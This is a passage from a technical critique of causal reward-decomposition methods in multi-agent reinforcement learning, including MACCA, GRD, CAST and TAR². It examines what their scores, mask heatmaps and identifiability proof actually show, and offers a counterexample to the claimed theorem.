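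| MACCA, dynamic learned mask, no threshold | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| MACCA, dynamic learned mask, with threshold | 0.73 ± 0.04 |

The best evidence from scores that the masks matter is that MACCA beat plain OMAR only with a learned mask. With every mask entry set to 1, it did slightly worse than OMAR, so splitting the reward did not help by itself.

The result doesn't establish that the learned masks contain the right variables. Even with a mask of all ones, the reward model could in principle have learned the true rewards. It did badly because it failed to learn them from the data, and several things besides a correct mask can make learning easier, including the sparsity penalty. When every mask entry is fixed at 1, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect training, so this variant lost its regularisation (pressure towards simpler models, which reduces overfitting) as well as its learned mask.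 Ordinary regularisation of the reward model's weights might have recovered part of the difference.

The dynamic mask also adds a second network that rescales the reward model's inputs at every step. That makes the whole model more flexible, whether or not its masks are causally correct.

If the rules of a battle stay the same throughout, a static mask that includes every variable the reward ever depends on is correct and loses no information. Yet the static mask reached only 0.50, against 0.73 for the dynamic one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a full multi-agent graph is hard to learn directly, which would mean that the static mask was wrong. Alternatively, the dynamic mask may have done better because it is more flexible. The ablation doesn't include a run with random masks of the same density, which would have helped to show whether it matters which entries are on.

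### Changing the penalty

Another way to vary the mask is to change the weight of the sparsity penalty. Wang and colleagues did this for MACCA on expert recordings of Cooperative Navigation, and Zhang and colleagues did it for GRD on the Swimmer robot. Mask density is the share of state entries that are on. Both papers call it "sparsity", although it falls as the masks get sparser. At the end of training, the results were:

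| Method and task | Penalty weight λ₁ | Mask density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACCA, Cooperative Navigation | 0 | 0.72 | 69 ± 20 |
| | 0.007 | 0.13 | 112 ± 4 |
| | 0.05 | 0.10 | 76 ± 34 |
| | 0.5 | 0.01 | 59 ± 35 |
| GRD, Swimmer | 0 | 0.78 | 159 ± 25 |
| | 0.000003 | 0.50 | 220 ± 102 |
| | 0.000005 | 0.66 | 262 ± 94 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.17 | 158 ± 90 |

The Swimmer scores are total rewards, so they are on a different scale from MACCA's. In both tasks an intermediate penalty does best. Both papers attribute this to dense masks including redundant variables and very sparse masks removing variables that the reward model needs. This explanation is sensible, and it makes the scores some evidence about the masks, because we would have no reason to expect a peak if the mask made no difference to the rewards.

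MACCA's detailed results weaken the link, because much of the change in score evidently comes from something other than the number of mask entries that are on. Each agent's state mask has 54 entries, so the settings with densities of 0.13 and 0.10 have about seven and five entries on, yet their scores differ by 36 points. In the run at λ₁ = 0.05, the density fell only from 0.11 to 0.10 between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, while the score rose from 24 to 76.

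The sparsest setting, a density of 0.01, leaves each agent with half a state entry on average, so many of the masks must be completely blank. Blank masks can't be correct, because rewards in Cooperative Navigation depend on distances to landmarks. Even so, the average score was 59, no worse than the 44.7 that OMAR reached with the team reward.

This could happen in at least two ways. First, OMAR is designed to stay close to the recorded actions, which here come from an expert, so even a poor reward may do limited damage. Second, the sizes of the dynamic action mask's entries depend on the whole state, so they can pass information about the state to the reward model even when the state mask is blank.

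The action masks affect the score even less. When Wang and colleagues raised λ₂, the penalty weight on action entries, from 0 to 5, the final density fell from 1.0 to 0.75 and the scores stayed between 100 and 112. At the setting used for the main result, every action entry was on, which would mean that each agent's reward depends directly on every other agent's movements. The scores vary too little to show whether that is correct.

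In the Swimmer results, the densest mask kept more than three quarters of the state variables and the sparsest kept fewer than a fifth, yet they ended with scores of 159 and 158. The scores alone therefore don't show how many variables GRD kept. A larger penalty did not always give a sparser mask either, since raising λ₁ from 0.000003 to 0.000005 made it denser. With five seeds and standard deviations near 100, the ranking of the three penalised settings is uncertain.

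GRD's masks also determine which variables the policy receives, so its scores depend on more than the quality of its estimated rewards. A very sparse mask can hurt the policy by hiding information from it, even if the estimated rewards are good. Hiding variables can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of GRD whose policy received every state variable, and it scored lower than the full method on all eight robots. Some of GRD's advantage therefore comes from a shorter input list and not from better rewards.

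One GRD experiment does tie the score to particular mask entries. The simulator leaves 84 of the Ant robot's 111 state variables unused. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to these variables when evaluating trained policies. GRD's policies performed as well as before, while those of the competing methods got worse. This is good evidence that GRD had dropped irrelevant variables from the policy's input, but the experiment doesn't test which of the remaining variables affect the reward directly.

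The choice of λ₁ is a last problem with the sweeps. Wang and colleagues used 0.007 for expert recordings in their main experiments, and that value also scored best in the sweep. The penalty λ₁ determines how many mask entries are on, so if researchers choose it by its score, that score is no longer independent evidence for the mask.

### Wrong masks that a score can and cannot expose

A score can reveal some errors that the training loss doesn't. In the simpler warehouse, swapping the two robots' masks left the predicted team reward unchanged, but it would change the policies. Robot 1 would learn to approach robot 2 instead of the station, and robot 2 would receive a reward that its own movements couldn't affect. Crates would stop arriving, and the score would drop. The best reason to treat a good score as evidence for a mask is that badly wrong rewards should lead the agents to learn bad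 policies.

Other errors don't affect the score. In the warehouse log where battery charge and position always change together, a mask that includes charge instead of position gives the same reward at every recorded step. MACCA trains its policies on those steps and rewards, so the right mask and the wrong one would produce the same training data and, apart from random variation, the same policies. More generally, even good scores from this kind of training can't distinguish between masks that give the same rewards on the recorded steps.

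Different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Suppose robot 1 loses a point whenever its charge falls below 50 percent and gets the point back when the charge rises above 50 percent again. If every shift begins and ends with a full battery, the lost and regained points cancel, so each way of working earns the same total as before and the best policy is unchanged. But the reward at a single step now depends on the battery, so the correct mask entry for the battery has changed from 0 to 1.

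The fine is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. This technique assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward. Over an episode, the potentials cancel except those of the first and last states, so under suitable conditions the best policy stays the same.

*TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to argue that its way of splitting rewards is safe. Each agent's share is the episode's reward multiplied by a weight for the time step and a weight for the agent. The agent then learns from the original reward plus its own share. According to the paper's theorem, any policy that is optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original reward. The proof doesn't assume that the weights are accurate, so it would also hold for a model that consistently credited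 the wrong agent.

The theorem is probably too strong as stated. Standard shaping needs a potential that depends only on the state, but the potential in this proof also depends on the reward for the whole episode. Suppose robot 1 can choose between an episode worth 10 points, where it gets a tenth of the credit, and one worth 9 points, where it gets nine tenths. Adding its share to the original reward gives 11 for the first and 17.1 for the second, so robot 1 would prefer the worse episode.

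An even split shows the same thing about credit without this difficulty. If each of two robots always receives half of the team reward, the best joint policy stays the same, although the split contains no information about who did what. Kapoor and colleagues included an even split over agents and time steps among their baselines, in simulated football and a lightweight version of the StarCraft battles. Its performance levelled off early, and TAR² did better. Better credit can therefore speed up learning even where it doesn't change the optimum, so a score after limited training gives some information about the estimated rewards. But TAR² got its results without a causal mask, and Kapoor and colleagues leave a detailed study of interpretability to later work.

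Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim in the theory behind CAST, that applying an increasing function to the individual rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This holds when only one step counts, but it can fail when rewards are summed over several steps. Suppose a steady route earns a robot 2 points at each of two steps, and a slow-starting route earns 0 and then 3. The steady route has the higher total, 4 to 3. If we cube every reward, which is an increasing function, the slow-starting route has the higher total, 27 to 16. Where the claim does hold, CAST could recover the wrong reward values and still train the right policy.

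### Causal models don't always raise scores

A good score would be stronger evidence that the masks are right if correct causal structure reliably improved learning. Results outside this family of methods are mixed. Cao and colleagues report that their causal exploration method beat existing ones across 21 tasks in StarCraft and simulated football, but Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference*, found no consistent benefit.

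Each agent had its own causal graph of actions, observations and rewards. The agents first acted at random, and the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, learned the graphs from that data. During training, the agents used the graphs to predict the reward for each available action and ruled out the least promising ones. These graphs were used to filter actions rather than mask reward variables, but the same question arises of whether better scores show that a learned graph is correct.

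The experiments tested three learning algorithms on three tasks, with ten runs each. In one task the agents navigated to separate goals, in another they moved as a flock, and in "give-way" they had to let each other pass in a narrow corridor. The filter helped independent learners in the navigation task but made them worse in the other two. It helped VDN and QMIX, which combine the agents' Q-values, in flocking and give-way. The unmodified algorithms were already close to the best possible score, which left little room for improvement.

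Briglia and colleagues did not check whether the graphs were correct, and they acknowledge that a wrong graph may explain the poor results in tasks such as give-way. They also suggest that the filter works less well because each agent learns its graph alone. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. In give-way, the same discovery procedure produced the graphs for all three algorithms, but judging the graphs by scores would mean calling them good for VDN and QMIX and bad for the independent learners.

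## What do the published pictures of masks show?

Unlike a score, a picture of a mask shows which entries are on, so a reader can compare them with the rules of the task. This is a more direct test, but it works only if the reader knows the rules and training could have produced a different picture.

### How to read a mask heatmap

A mask heatmap is a grid of coloured cells. In the simplest layout, each row stands for one reward and each column for one state or action variable. A heatmap for the two warehouse robots would have two rows and eight columns, like the table of their masks, but with colours instead of ones and zeros.

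The colour of a cell gives the value of the mask entry on a scale from 0 to 1. The GRD and MACCA papers both call this value the probability that the causal arrow exists. But neither method includes a check that, for example, 70 percent of the arrows with a value of 0.7 are real, so it is safer to read the colour as showing whether the learned model includes the arrow than as a degree of confidence that the arrow exists.

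In GRD's pictures, darker cells have higher values, while MACCA's colour scale runs from yellow for low values to blue for high ones. The default scale in Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, uses yellow for the highest values, so a reader who skips MACCA's caption could easily read the figure backwards.

Masks change during training, so what a picture shows also depends on when it was taken. GRD's main figure has snapshots after 10,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps. In MACCA's main setting for expert recordings of Cooperative Navigation, the density of the state masks was 0.94 after 10,000 training steps, 0.28 after 50,000 and 0.13 after 200,000. At those densities, a row of 54 cells would have about 51, 15 and 7 cells on.

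### Cooperative Navigation, variable by variable

MACCA's figure has two parts. One sets the 54 state variables of the three agents against the three individual rewards, and the other does the same for the six action variables. Each agent contributes 18 state variables, numbered from 0. The preprint links to OpenAI's public code for the simulator, which lists them in this order:

| Entries | Variables | Does the reward depend on them in OpenAI's code? |
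|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The agent's velocity | Yes, because the agents move before the simulator computes the reward |
| 2–3 | The agent's position | Not beyond what the offsets already contain |
| 4–9 | Offsets to the three landmarks | Yes |
| 10–13 | Offsets to the two other agents | Yes, through collisions |
| 14–17 | Messages from the two other agents | No, they are always zero |

Wang and colleagues report that the state mask starts with every variable on and comes to emphasise "the 4th to 10th dimensions of each agent". They write that entries 4 to 13 have an intuitive link to the individual rewards, and that MACCA converges in a direction consistent with this. They conclude from this that the figure supports the method's interpretability. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they also promise "accurate and interpretable credit assignment".

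The agreement is good for the landmarks and poor for the other agents. If we count from 0, the 4th to 10th variables are the six landmark offsets and one of the four offsets to other agents. If we count from 1, they are the agent's vertical position and the six landmark offsets. Either way, the emphasised range excludes at least three of the four offsets to other agents, even though the task penalises collisions.

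Entries 10 to 13 may be pale because expert agents rarely collide, so expert recordings would contain little evidence about the collision penalty. The model could also predict collisions without these entries, because the landmark offsets of two agents determine the offset between them. Under either explanation, it would be wrong to conclude from the pale cells that collisions don't matter.

The description also doesn't say which agents' variables feed into each agent's reward, although this matters most for credit assignment. If the 4th to 10th variables of all three agents were on in every row, each row would have 21 cells on. At the final density, only about seven are on. These could be the agent's own landmark offsets and one more variable, or a few variables from each agent. The emphasis on all three agents could come from an earlier point in training, or from different rows emphasising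 different agents.

Which of these masks is correct depends on the exact reward rule. In OpenAI's code, all agents lose the same number of points for each landmark, based on the distance from that landmark to the nearest agent. An agent also loses a point when it collides with another. Agent 1's reward therefore depends on the landmark offsets of all three agents, so a mask that kept only agent 1's own offsets would be wrong.

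Velocity should be on as well. The simulator moves the agents before it computes the reward, so the reward stored with a state depends on where the agents go next. A velocity of 1 carries an agent 0.075 units before the simulator measures the distances. This effect is small, but it is direct given the variables in the log. Wang and colleagues do not include velocity among the variables with an intuitive link to the reward.

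However, the recordings can't come from this rule unchanged, because it only subtracts points and the preprint reports positive average scores, about 160 for the random policy and 517 for the expert. The preprint describes the modified reward in one sentence, as based on distance to targets with collision penalties, and doesn't give the formula. If each agent's reward used only its own distances, the correct mask would be much sparser than under OpenAI's rule. Without the formula, readers can judge whether the figure is plausible but can't tell whether each cell is correct.

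### Why the starting values matter

Wang and colleagues started the state entries near 1 and the action entries near 0 to make the learning process easier to see. This choice affects what we can infer from the picture.

Suppose the warehouse log also had a column for a door sensor that always reads 0. The masked value is then 0 whatever the mask entry is, so the entry has no effect on the predicted reward. If we train the entry directly, only a sparsity penalty can change it, by shrinking it to 0. Without a penalty, the entry keeps its initial value, so on the same data the sensor would look like a strong cause if the entry started near 1 and irrelevant if it started near 0.

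OpenAI's version of Cooperative Navigation has 12 message variables that never change, because the agents never send anything. Fitting the rewards does not directly push their mask entries up or down, although these entries can shift when others do, because MACCA computes the mask with a network. If their cells turn pale, that mostly confirms that the sparsity penalty works. It does not show that MACCA can tell a cause of the reward from a variable that is only correlated with it.

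For variables that do change, an entry may fall from 1 because the variable is irrelevant, or because its benefit to the fit was smaller than the penalty, which pushes every entry down. One run without a penalty on the state entries helps to distinguish these explanations. In that run, the mask's density fell from 0.98 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 200,000, compared with 0.13 in the main setting. So some entries fall without a penalty, but most of the blank cells in the final mask depend on the penalty.

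A rise from 0 is more informative, because the penalty works against it. The action entries rose in every setting that Wang and colleagues tried, so something in the fit clearly raised them. With a penalty weight of 5, about 700 times the usual one, no action entries were on after 10,000 steps, but 34 percent were on after 50,000 and 75 percent after 200,000.

That is good evidence that the model uses the action entries, but weaker evidence that each action is a cause of each agent's reward, because open action entries can also give the reward model information about the state. Whether each action is a cause again depends on the missing formula. Under OpenAI's rule, every agent's movement can affect every agent's reward, because any of them may be the nearest to a landmark. If rewards depended only on an agent's own distances and collisions, another agent's action would matter only when the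 two were about to touch, and a good dynamic mask would switch it off the rest of the time.

A simple control would be to repeat the training with the starting values reversed, but the preprint reports no such run. If the state entries rose from 0 to the same pattern they reach when they start at 1, the penalty alone could not explain the pattern.

### Ant: 84 variables to ignore

GRD's main heatmaps are for Ant, a four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues note that the simulator uses only the first 27 of Ant's 111 state variables. This looks like an ideal test, because we know in advance which 84 cells should be off.

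After 10,000 steps, GRD had switched off, with high probability, 75 percent of the arrows from state variables to the reward. The mask is reported as having 376 entries, which is the state size of a different robot, the Humanoid, but the mask beside it has eight actions, as Ant does, so the percentages are presumably for Ant. For Ant's 111 entries, 75 percent is about 83, almost exactly the number of unused variables.

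The match doesn't prove that the same entries are involved. The heatmap shows only the first 54 variables, so it includes 27 of the unused ones and omits the other 57. But Zhang and colleagues confirm that none of those 27 has an arrow to the reward.

How impressive this is depends on what the unused variables contain. The paper's plots label the task Ant-v2, a version from Gym, OpenAI's library of test tasks. In Ant-v2, the last 84 variables are contact forces, six for each of 14 body parts. Gym's documentation warns of reports that these forces are always zero with newer releases of the software that connects Gym to the physics simulator.

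The GRD paper doesn't state which release it used. In older releases the forces vary, and Ant's reward subtracts a small term that depends on them, so it would be odd to call them unused. So the forces were more likely constant zeros. If so, they couldn't help predict the reward, and a sparsity penalty was enough to remove them without causal discovery.

Even GRD's tiny penalty, whose weight on state entries is 0.00001 for Ant, would be enough on its own to bring an arrow's probability close to zero. GRD uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A parameter with a tiny but steady gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate, 0.0003, at each update. If an arrow starts with a probability of 0.5 and only the penalty acts on it, then after 5,000 updates ψ₀ is 1.5 lower and ψ₁ is 1.5 higher, which brings the probability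 down to about 0.05.

Constant zeros would also change how we should interpret the experiment in which noise in the unused variables hurt the competing methods but not GRD. A network can't adjust a weight whose input is always zero, so that weight keeps its random starting value. Noise added at evaluation passes through these untrained weights and disturbs the policy. GRD avoids this by cutting off the inputs, which is a practical advantage. But the other methods could fail this way without having learned a false connection between contact forces and reward.

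The 27 variables that do change are a harder test. In Ant, most of the reward comes from moving forwards, and the 14th variable is the forward velocity of the body, so a mask that leaves it out would be suspicious. Joint angles and speeds should also have some effect, because they influence how far the body moves during the step. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss any of these cells individually. They report that training filters out more entries after the first snapshot, but they don't report whether those variables were irrelevant.

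### Errors that the Ant picture does expose

GRD also learns arrows from one time step to the next, and some of those in the picture are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out dark cells that represent arrows from some state variables to the unused ones at the next step. If the unused variables are constant, nothing causes them to change, so these arrows are false.

The percentages imply that some arrows from the actions are also false. Eight actions and 111 state variables make 888 possible arrows, of which 216 lead to variables that the simulator uses. After 10,000 steps, GRD had confidently switched off 70 percent of the 888, leaving about 266. Even if those included all 216 arrows to used variables, about 50 would lead to unused ones.

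Zhang and colleagues reply that such redundant arrows don't affect the policy, because the unused variables have no arrow to the reward and so are left out of the policy's input. That is true, but the redundant arrows still matter to someone reading the heatmap as an explanation, because they show that a dark cell can be wrong even in the part of the model that is easier to train.

### Action arrows and the cost of movement

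In Ant, the arrows from all eight actions to the reward remain in the mask throughout training. Zhang and colleagues link this to the control cost, a deduction equal to the sum of the squared actions. Every action enters that sum, so these arrows are correct.

It is a weak test, though, because with no penalty on them, these arrows would stay on if they started on, unless the fit turned them off. Starting values would help a reader judge how much the data contributed, but the paper doesn't report any for GRD's arrows.

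A second set of heatmaps, for the Swimmer robot, shows the same pattern, with arrows to the reward from every action and every state variable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true graph to compare with, and instead judge whether the arrows are reasonable. They again attribute the action arrows to the control cost, and suggest that every state variable matters because any movement of the front tip or joints can change the robot's position.

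The control cost is an unlikely explanation for Swimmer. In Gym's version, the cost is 0.0001 times the sum of the two squared actions, and each action lies between −1 and 1. It can therefore be at most 0.0002 points per step, or 0.2 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. GRD's total rewards on this task are mostly between 150 and 290, and training uses only episode totals, so such a small cost would be very hard to detect. The arrows may well be right, but a more plausible reason for them is that the actions move the robot forwards.

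The state arrows have a similar problem. The penalty weights for Swimmer are 10⁻⁷ on states and 10⁻⁹ on actions, so the penalties did little to remove arrows. In the paper's penalty sweep, a state weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵ left only 17 percent of the state arrows on. If the figure had shown that mask, a reader would have had to explain why only one or two of the eight state variables matter. Since the same robot can produce either mask, a plausible explanation of one is only weak evidence that the mask is right.

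In Swimmer, the arrows from actions to the next state are more convincing because they match the robot's mechanics and the model learned them from recorded next states. The first action turns the first joint, and the mask connects it to the rotation speeds of the front tip and both joints. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for the second action.

### What is known about CAST's pictures

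CAST's masks should be easier to draw than MACCA's because each agent has one static mask, with a single row for the whole episode and no columns for actions. In the AAMAS extended abstract, Zhang and colleagues mention "visualizations that reveal meaningful causal structure", but its three pages contain no heatmap. The abstract of their full RLC paper says that the visualisation demonstrates interpretability. Neither abstract names a variable that the masks keep or drop, or a reward rule that the masks were compared with.

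Readers will probably need to interpret the columns with care too. CAST's masks cover the agents' observations, which overlap heavily in tasks such as Cooperative Navigation. In OpenAI's version, moving one agent changes 16 of the 54 entries: its position, its offsets to the landmarks and to the other agents, and the others' offsets to it. A heatmap shows these as 16 separate cells, although moving the agent can't change only one of them.

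### What a coloured cell leaves out

A cell has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the reward. In the warehouse, robot 1 earns three points for holding a crate and loses points for running its motor, yet both cells would have the same colour. For CAST, an added sign would be hard to interpret. According to its own theory, the method can recover individual rewards only up to a transformation that may reverse them, so that a higher estimate means a lower true reward.

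The colour of a cell also does not show the size of an effect. The control cost in Gym's Ant can reach 4 points per step, which is 20,000 times the maximum in Swimmer, but the action cells are on in the figures for both environments.

Heatmaps also don't show interactions between variables. Two agents in Cooperative Navigation collide only if their horizontal and vertical offsets are both small. If they are far apart vertically, a small change in the horizontal offset doesn't change the penalty. A heatmap gives each offset its own cell and can't show that one matters only in combination with the other.

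This is especially a problem for MACCA, because its masks change with the state. A cell with a mid-range colour could mean that the entry is half on in every state, or that it is fully on in some states and off in others, and the figure shows the average. The second case would be much more interesting, because the mask could then show when one agent starts to affect another's reward. It's unclear from the caption whether the figure shows one state or an average over many.

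The captions also don't give the number of training runs behind each picture. The masks may vary between runs, as the scores do. They can also change during training. In the Swimmer sweep, the average density at a penalty of 0.000005 rose from 0.56 to 0.77 over the first half of training and then fell to 0.66. A heatmap from one run at one moment can't show whether another run would have kept the same variables.

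## Can each agent's reward be recovered from the team reward?

Wang and colleagues support MACCA's heatmaps with a theorem as well as experiments. The theorem concerns identifiability, which means that unlimited data of the kind in the log, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer. If the masks were identifiable, a model that fitted enough data well enough would have to find the right ones, and the weakness of scores and pictures as evidence would matter much less.

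The theorem covers a log of the joint state, joint action and team reward, with no individual rewards. If the data follow the masked reward equation and satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness, all the masks and the reward function $f$ are supposed to be identifiable. The 2023 preprint has a proof in its appendix, and Wang and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2025 journal version.

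The theorem is false as stated in the preprint's main text, and a team with two agents and two variables is a counterexample. The proof reaches a unique answer, but the uniqueness comes from a regression penalty, not from the data.

### How the proof works

The proof starts by writing each individual reward as a weighted sum of features, plus noise:

$$r^i_t = W^\top \phi(s_t, a_t, i) + \epsilon_{i,t}$$

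A feature is a fixed function of the inputs, such as a robot's position, the square of its motor power or the product of two variables. The vector $\phi$ lists the features, and $W$ has one weight for each. All agents share the same weights, but the features can depend on the agent's number $i$. With enough features, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any reward function, so writing the reward this way is not a significant restriction.

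Adding up the agents' rewards gives

$$R_t = W^\top \Phi_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \Phi_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(s_t, a_t, i)$$

The individual rewards have now dropped out. The log contains $R_t$, and anyone can compute $\Phi_t$ from the logged states and actions, so finding $W$ is an ordinary regression problem. Wang and colleagues solve it with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights:

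$$C(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(R_t - W^\top \Phi_t\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

(This λ has nothing to do with the weights of MACCA's sparsity penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed-form solution:

$$W = \left(\lambda I + \Phi\Phi^\top\right)^{-1}\Phi R$$

Here $\Phi$ is a matrix with one column for each row of the log, $R$ is the list of recorded team rewards, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every positive λ, so there is exactly one solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data identify $W$, and therefore the masks and the individual rewards.

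The proof then gives a separate argument for the masks. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, two variables have no arrow between them exactly when they are independent given some set of the other variables. Tests of conditional independence should therefore reveal every arrow, including those into the individual rewards.

Even if the regression found the right individual rewards, $W$ would be an awkward substitute for a mask. It weights features, which may combine several variables, and ridge regression almost never makes a weight exactly zero. $W$ is also a single vector for the whole log, whereas MACCA's learned masks change from step to step.

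### Two agents and two variables

Suppose the log contains two variables, x₁ and x₂, and a team reward that is always x₁ + x₂. The true reward is x₁ for agent 1 and x₂ for agent 2. At a step where x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, the agents therefore earn 3 and 1, and the log shows 4. At least four models fit this log:

| Model | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Masks | Entries on | Rewards at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 |
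|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | x₁ | x₂ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Swapped | x₂ | x₁ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| All to agent 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 | 4 and 0 |
| Even split | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 2 and 2 |

All four models predict the team reward perfectly at every step, so more data can't distinguish them. MACCA's L1 penalty is the same for the true model, the swapped one, and the one that gives all the reward to agent 1, because each has two mask entries on.

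Ridge regression instead gives the even split. Since $f$ can treat each agent differently, each agent needs its own copy of the features x₁ and x₂, so the summed feature vector is (x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂). The fit is perfect whenever the two weights on x₁ add up to 1 and the two weights on x₂ do too. The true weights, (1, 0, 0, 1), have squares that sum to 2. The weights (½, ½, ½, ½) fit just as well, but their squares sum to only 1. As λ approaches zero, ridge regression returns these smaller weights, which give the agents rewards of 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1.

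The even split occurs with any number of variables and any kind of feature, as long as every agent has its own copy of the same features. Exchanging two agents' weights changes neither the fit nor the penalty. If the exchange produced different weights, there would be two best solutions, but ridge regression has only one, and the proof relies on this uniqueness. The agents' weights must therefore be equal.

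Ridge regression gives a unique solution even when there is too little data. With only the row in which x₁ is 3, x₂ is 1 and the team reward is 4, it returns weights of 0.6 on x₁ and 0.2 on x₂ for each agent as λ approaches zero. The team reward is then 1.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, which is right for this row and wrong for nearly every other. Without the penalty, we would see that more than one set of weights fits the data, because $\Phi\Phi^\top$ would have no inverse.

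To repair the proof, Wang and colleagues would have to assume that no combination of the summed features is always zero, but in the example, the first feature minus the third is always zero. The same problem arises for any reward function that can use all the variables differently for each agent.

The general point is that we can take any functions $h_1, \ldots, h_N$ of the states and actions that sum to zero and add one to each agent's reward:

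$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r^i_t + h_i(s_t, a_t)\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i_t = R_t$$

In the warehouse, we could add a tenth of robot 1's battery charge to its own reward and subtract the same amount from robot 2's. The log would look the same, but the correct masks would now have a 1 for battery charge in both rows.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that make the agents' rewards sum to the team reward, because their guarantees depend on how accurately the learned model fits. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the model already fits perfectly, so a better fit would not help.

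### The sparsest masks can be wrong

A sparsity penalty would remove the battery from both masks, because including it adds two entries. But in the warehouse with two robots and eight variables, the true masks are not usually the sparsest ones that fit.

Each robot's true mask has three entries switched on, six in total. Suppose a model instead gives the whole team reward to robot 1 and nothing to robot 2. Robot 1's mask then needs five entries switched on (both positions, robot 1's load and both motor powers), and robot 2's mask needs none. This model fits the log perfectly, so if the masks are binary, the wrong model has the lower penalty.

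The wrong masks have fewer entries because robot 1's position, which affects both robots' rewards, appears in them once instead of twice. Assigning the whole team reward to one agent never increases the number of entries, and it reduces the number whenever two agents' rewards share a parent, which is likely to be common in cooperative tasks. Under OpenAI's rule for Cooperative Navigation, every agent's reward depends on all 18 landmark offsets, so the true masks have 54 entries for them. A model that assigned the whole landmark penalty to one agent would need only 18.

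MACCA's scores suggest that its training doesn't usually end in either of these extremes. An even split should train policies about as well as the team reward, but OMAR scored far higher with MACCA's estimates on the expert recordings of Cooperative Navigation. Something in the training seems to favour more useful splits, perhaps the starting values, the soft masks or the shape of the networks. The proof doesn't explain why, and a split that is useful for training may still not match the agents' actual rewards.

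### What independence tests can find

The argument from conditional independence has a simpler gap. Wang and colleagues define the set of variables in their proof as the states, the actions and the team reward. This set excludes the individual rewards, so no test on it can find an arrow into one of them.

In the example with x₁ and x₂, the tests would show that the team reward depends on both variables, which is true of all four models in the table. At best, the tests identify the variables that belong in at least one agent's mask. That would still be useful for showing, for example, that battery charge is in no agent's mask, but it doesn't show which agents' masks contain the other variables.

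Even if we could observe the individual rewards, adding them to the set would violate faithfulness. With two agents, agent 1's reward is the team reward minus agent 2's reward. Once we know those two numbers, x₁ adds no information about agent 1's reward, so x₁ and that reward are conditionally independent. But x₁ is a parent of that reward, and faithfulness rules out conditional independence between a parent and its child.

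This problem occurs in the GRD paper, where Zhang and colleagues include both the hidden rewards and their exact sum among the variables. Their faithfulness assumption therefore contradicts their equation for the return.

### Can each agent's own variables settle it?

Wang and colleagues could reply that their appendix allows arrows into agent $i$'s reward only from state and action variables with the same superscript $i$. Read literally, this means only an agent's own variables can affect its reward.

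Much of the theorem would then hold. If x₁ belongs to agent 1 and x₂ to agent 2, the swapped model and the even split are ruled out. When x₁ rises from 3 to 5 while x₂ stays at 1, the team reward rises by 2, and the whole increase must come from agent 1's reward. Ridge regression has one feature per agent and correctly returns rewards of 3 and 1. Only constants remain undetermined, since adding 7 to agent 1's reward and subtracting 7 from agent 2's changes neither the total nor the masks.

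*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same regression under this restriction. It studies teams that act in a fixed order, such as several language models working on one task, and describes assigning credit from a shared reward as underdetermined. Its model gives each agent a separate block of features, one for each of the agent's possible actions. With three agents and two actions each, the joint action "first, second, first" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

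They claim less for the regression than Wang and colleagues do, saying only that it finds the sum of one function per agent that best approximates the expected team reward. They then compare the fitted value of the action an agent chose with the average over its alternatives, and add the effect of that choice on later agents. The undetermined constants cancel in these comparisons.

In a test problem with 16 agents where the exact credits are known, the method's mean squared error was one thirtieth that of a method that gives every agent the same signal. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that the bias of their estimates disappears when the fit is exact. An exact fit does not guarantee this for MACCA, whose masks cover all agents' variables.

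However, the literal reading of MACCA's appendix is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint. The masks in the main equation and in the heatmap cover all agents' variables, and the features in the proof take the joint state and joint action as inputs. If only an agent's own variables could affect its reward, 36 of the 54 state cells in each row of the heatmap would be zero by assumption, and the heatmap couldn't show one agent's state affecting another's reward.

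The restriction also works only if the agents' own variables can vary separately. In Cooperative Navigation, agent 1's state includes its offset to agent 2, and agent 2's state includes the same offset with the opposite sign. Under OpenAI's rule, each agent loses one point when they collide. A model could subtract both points from agent 1's reward and none from agent 2's, using only agent 1's own variables, and the team reward would be the same.

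### Why it is easier to split a reward over time

The GRD paper has nearly the same proof, with time steps in place of agents. The argument is much stronger there because GRD applies one reward function to every step, and each step's reward can depend only on the state and action at that step.

Suppose a two-step episode has x = 3 at the first step and x = 1 at the second, and the true reward at each step is x. The log contains only the return, 4. If the reward function is a weight times x, the return is (3 + 1) times the weight, so the weight must be 1. The estimated rewards are then 3 and 1, which match the true rewards. A more complicated function has more weights and needs more episodes, but each new episode adds a constraint on the same weights.

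MACCA's agents also share one function, but it takes the agent's number as an input and can use every agent's variables. Removing the number wouldn't be enough to make each agent's reward recoverable. If two identical agents share the rule "my reward is my own x", the rule "my reward is my partner's x" would give the same team reward at every step.

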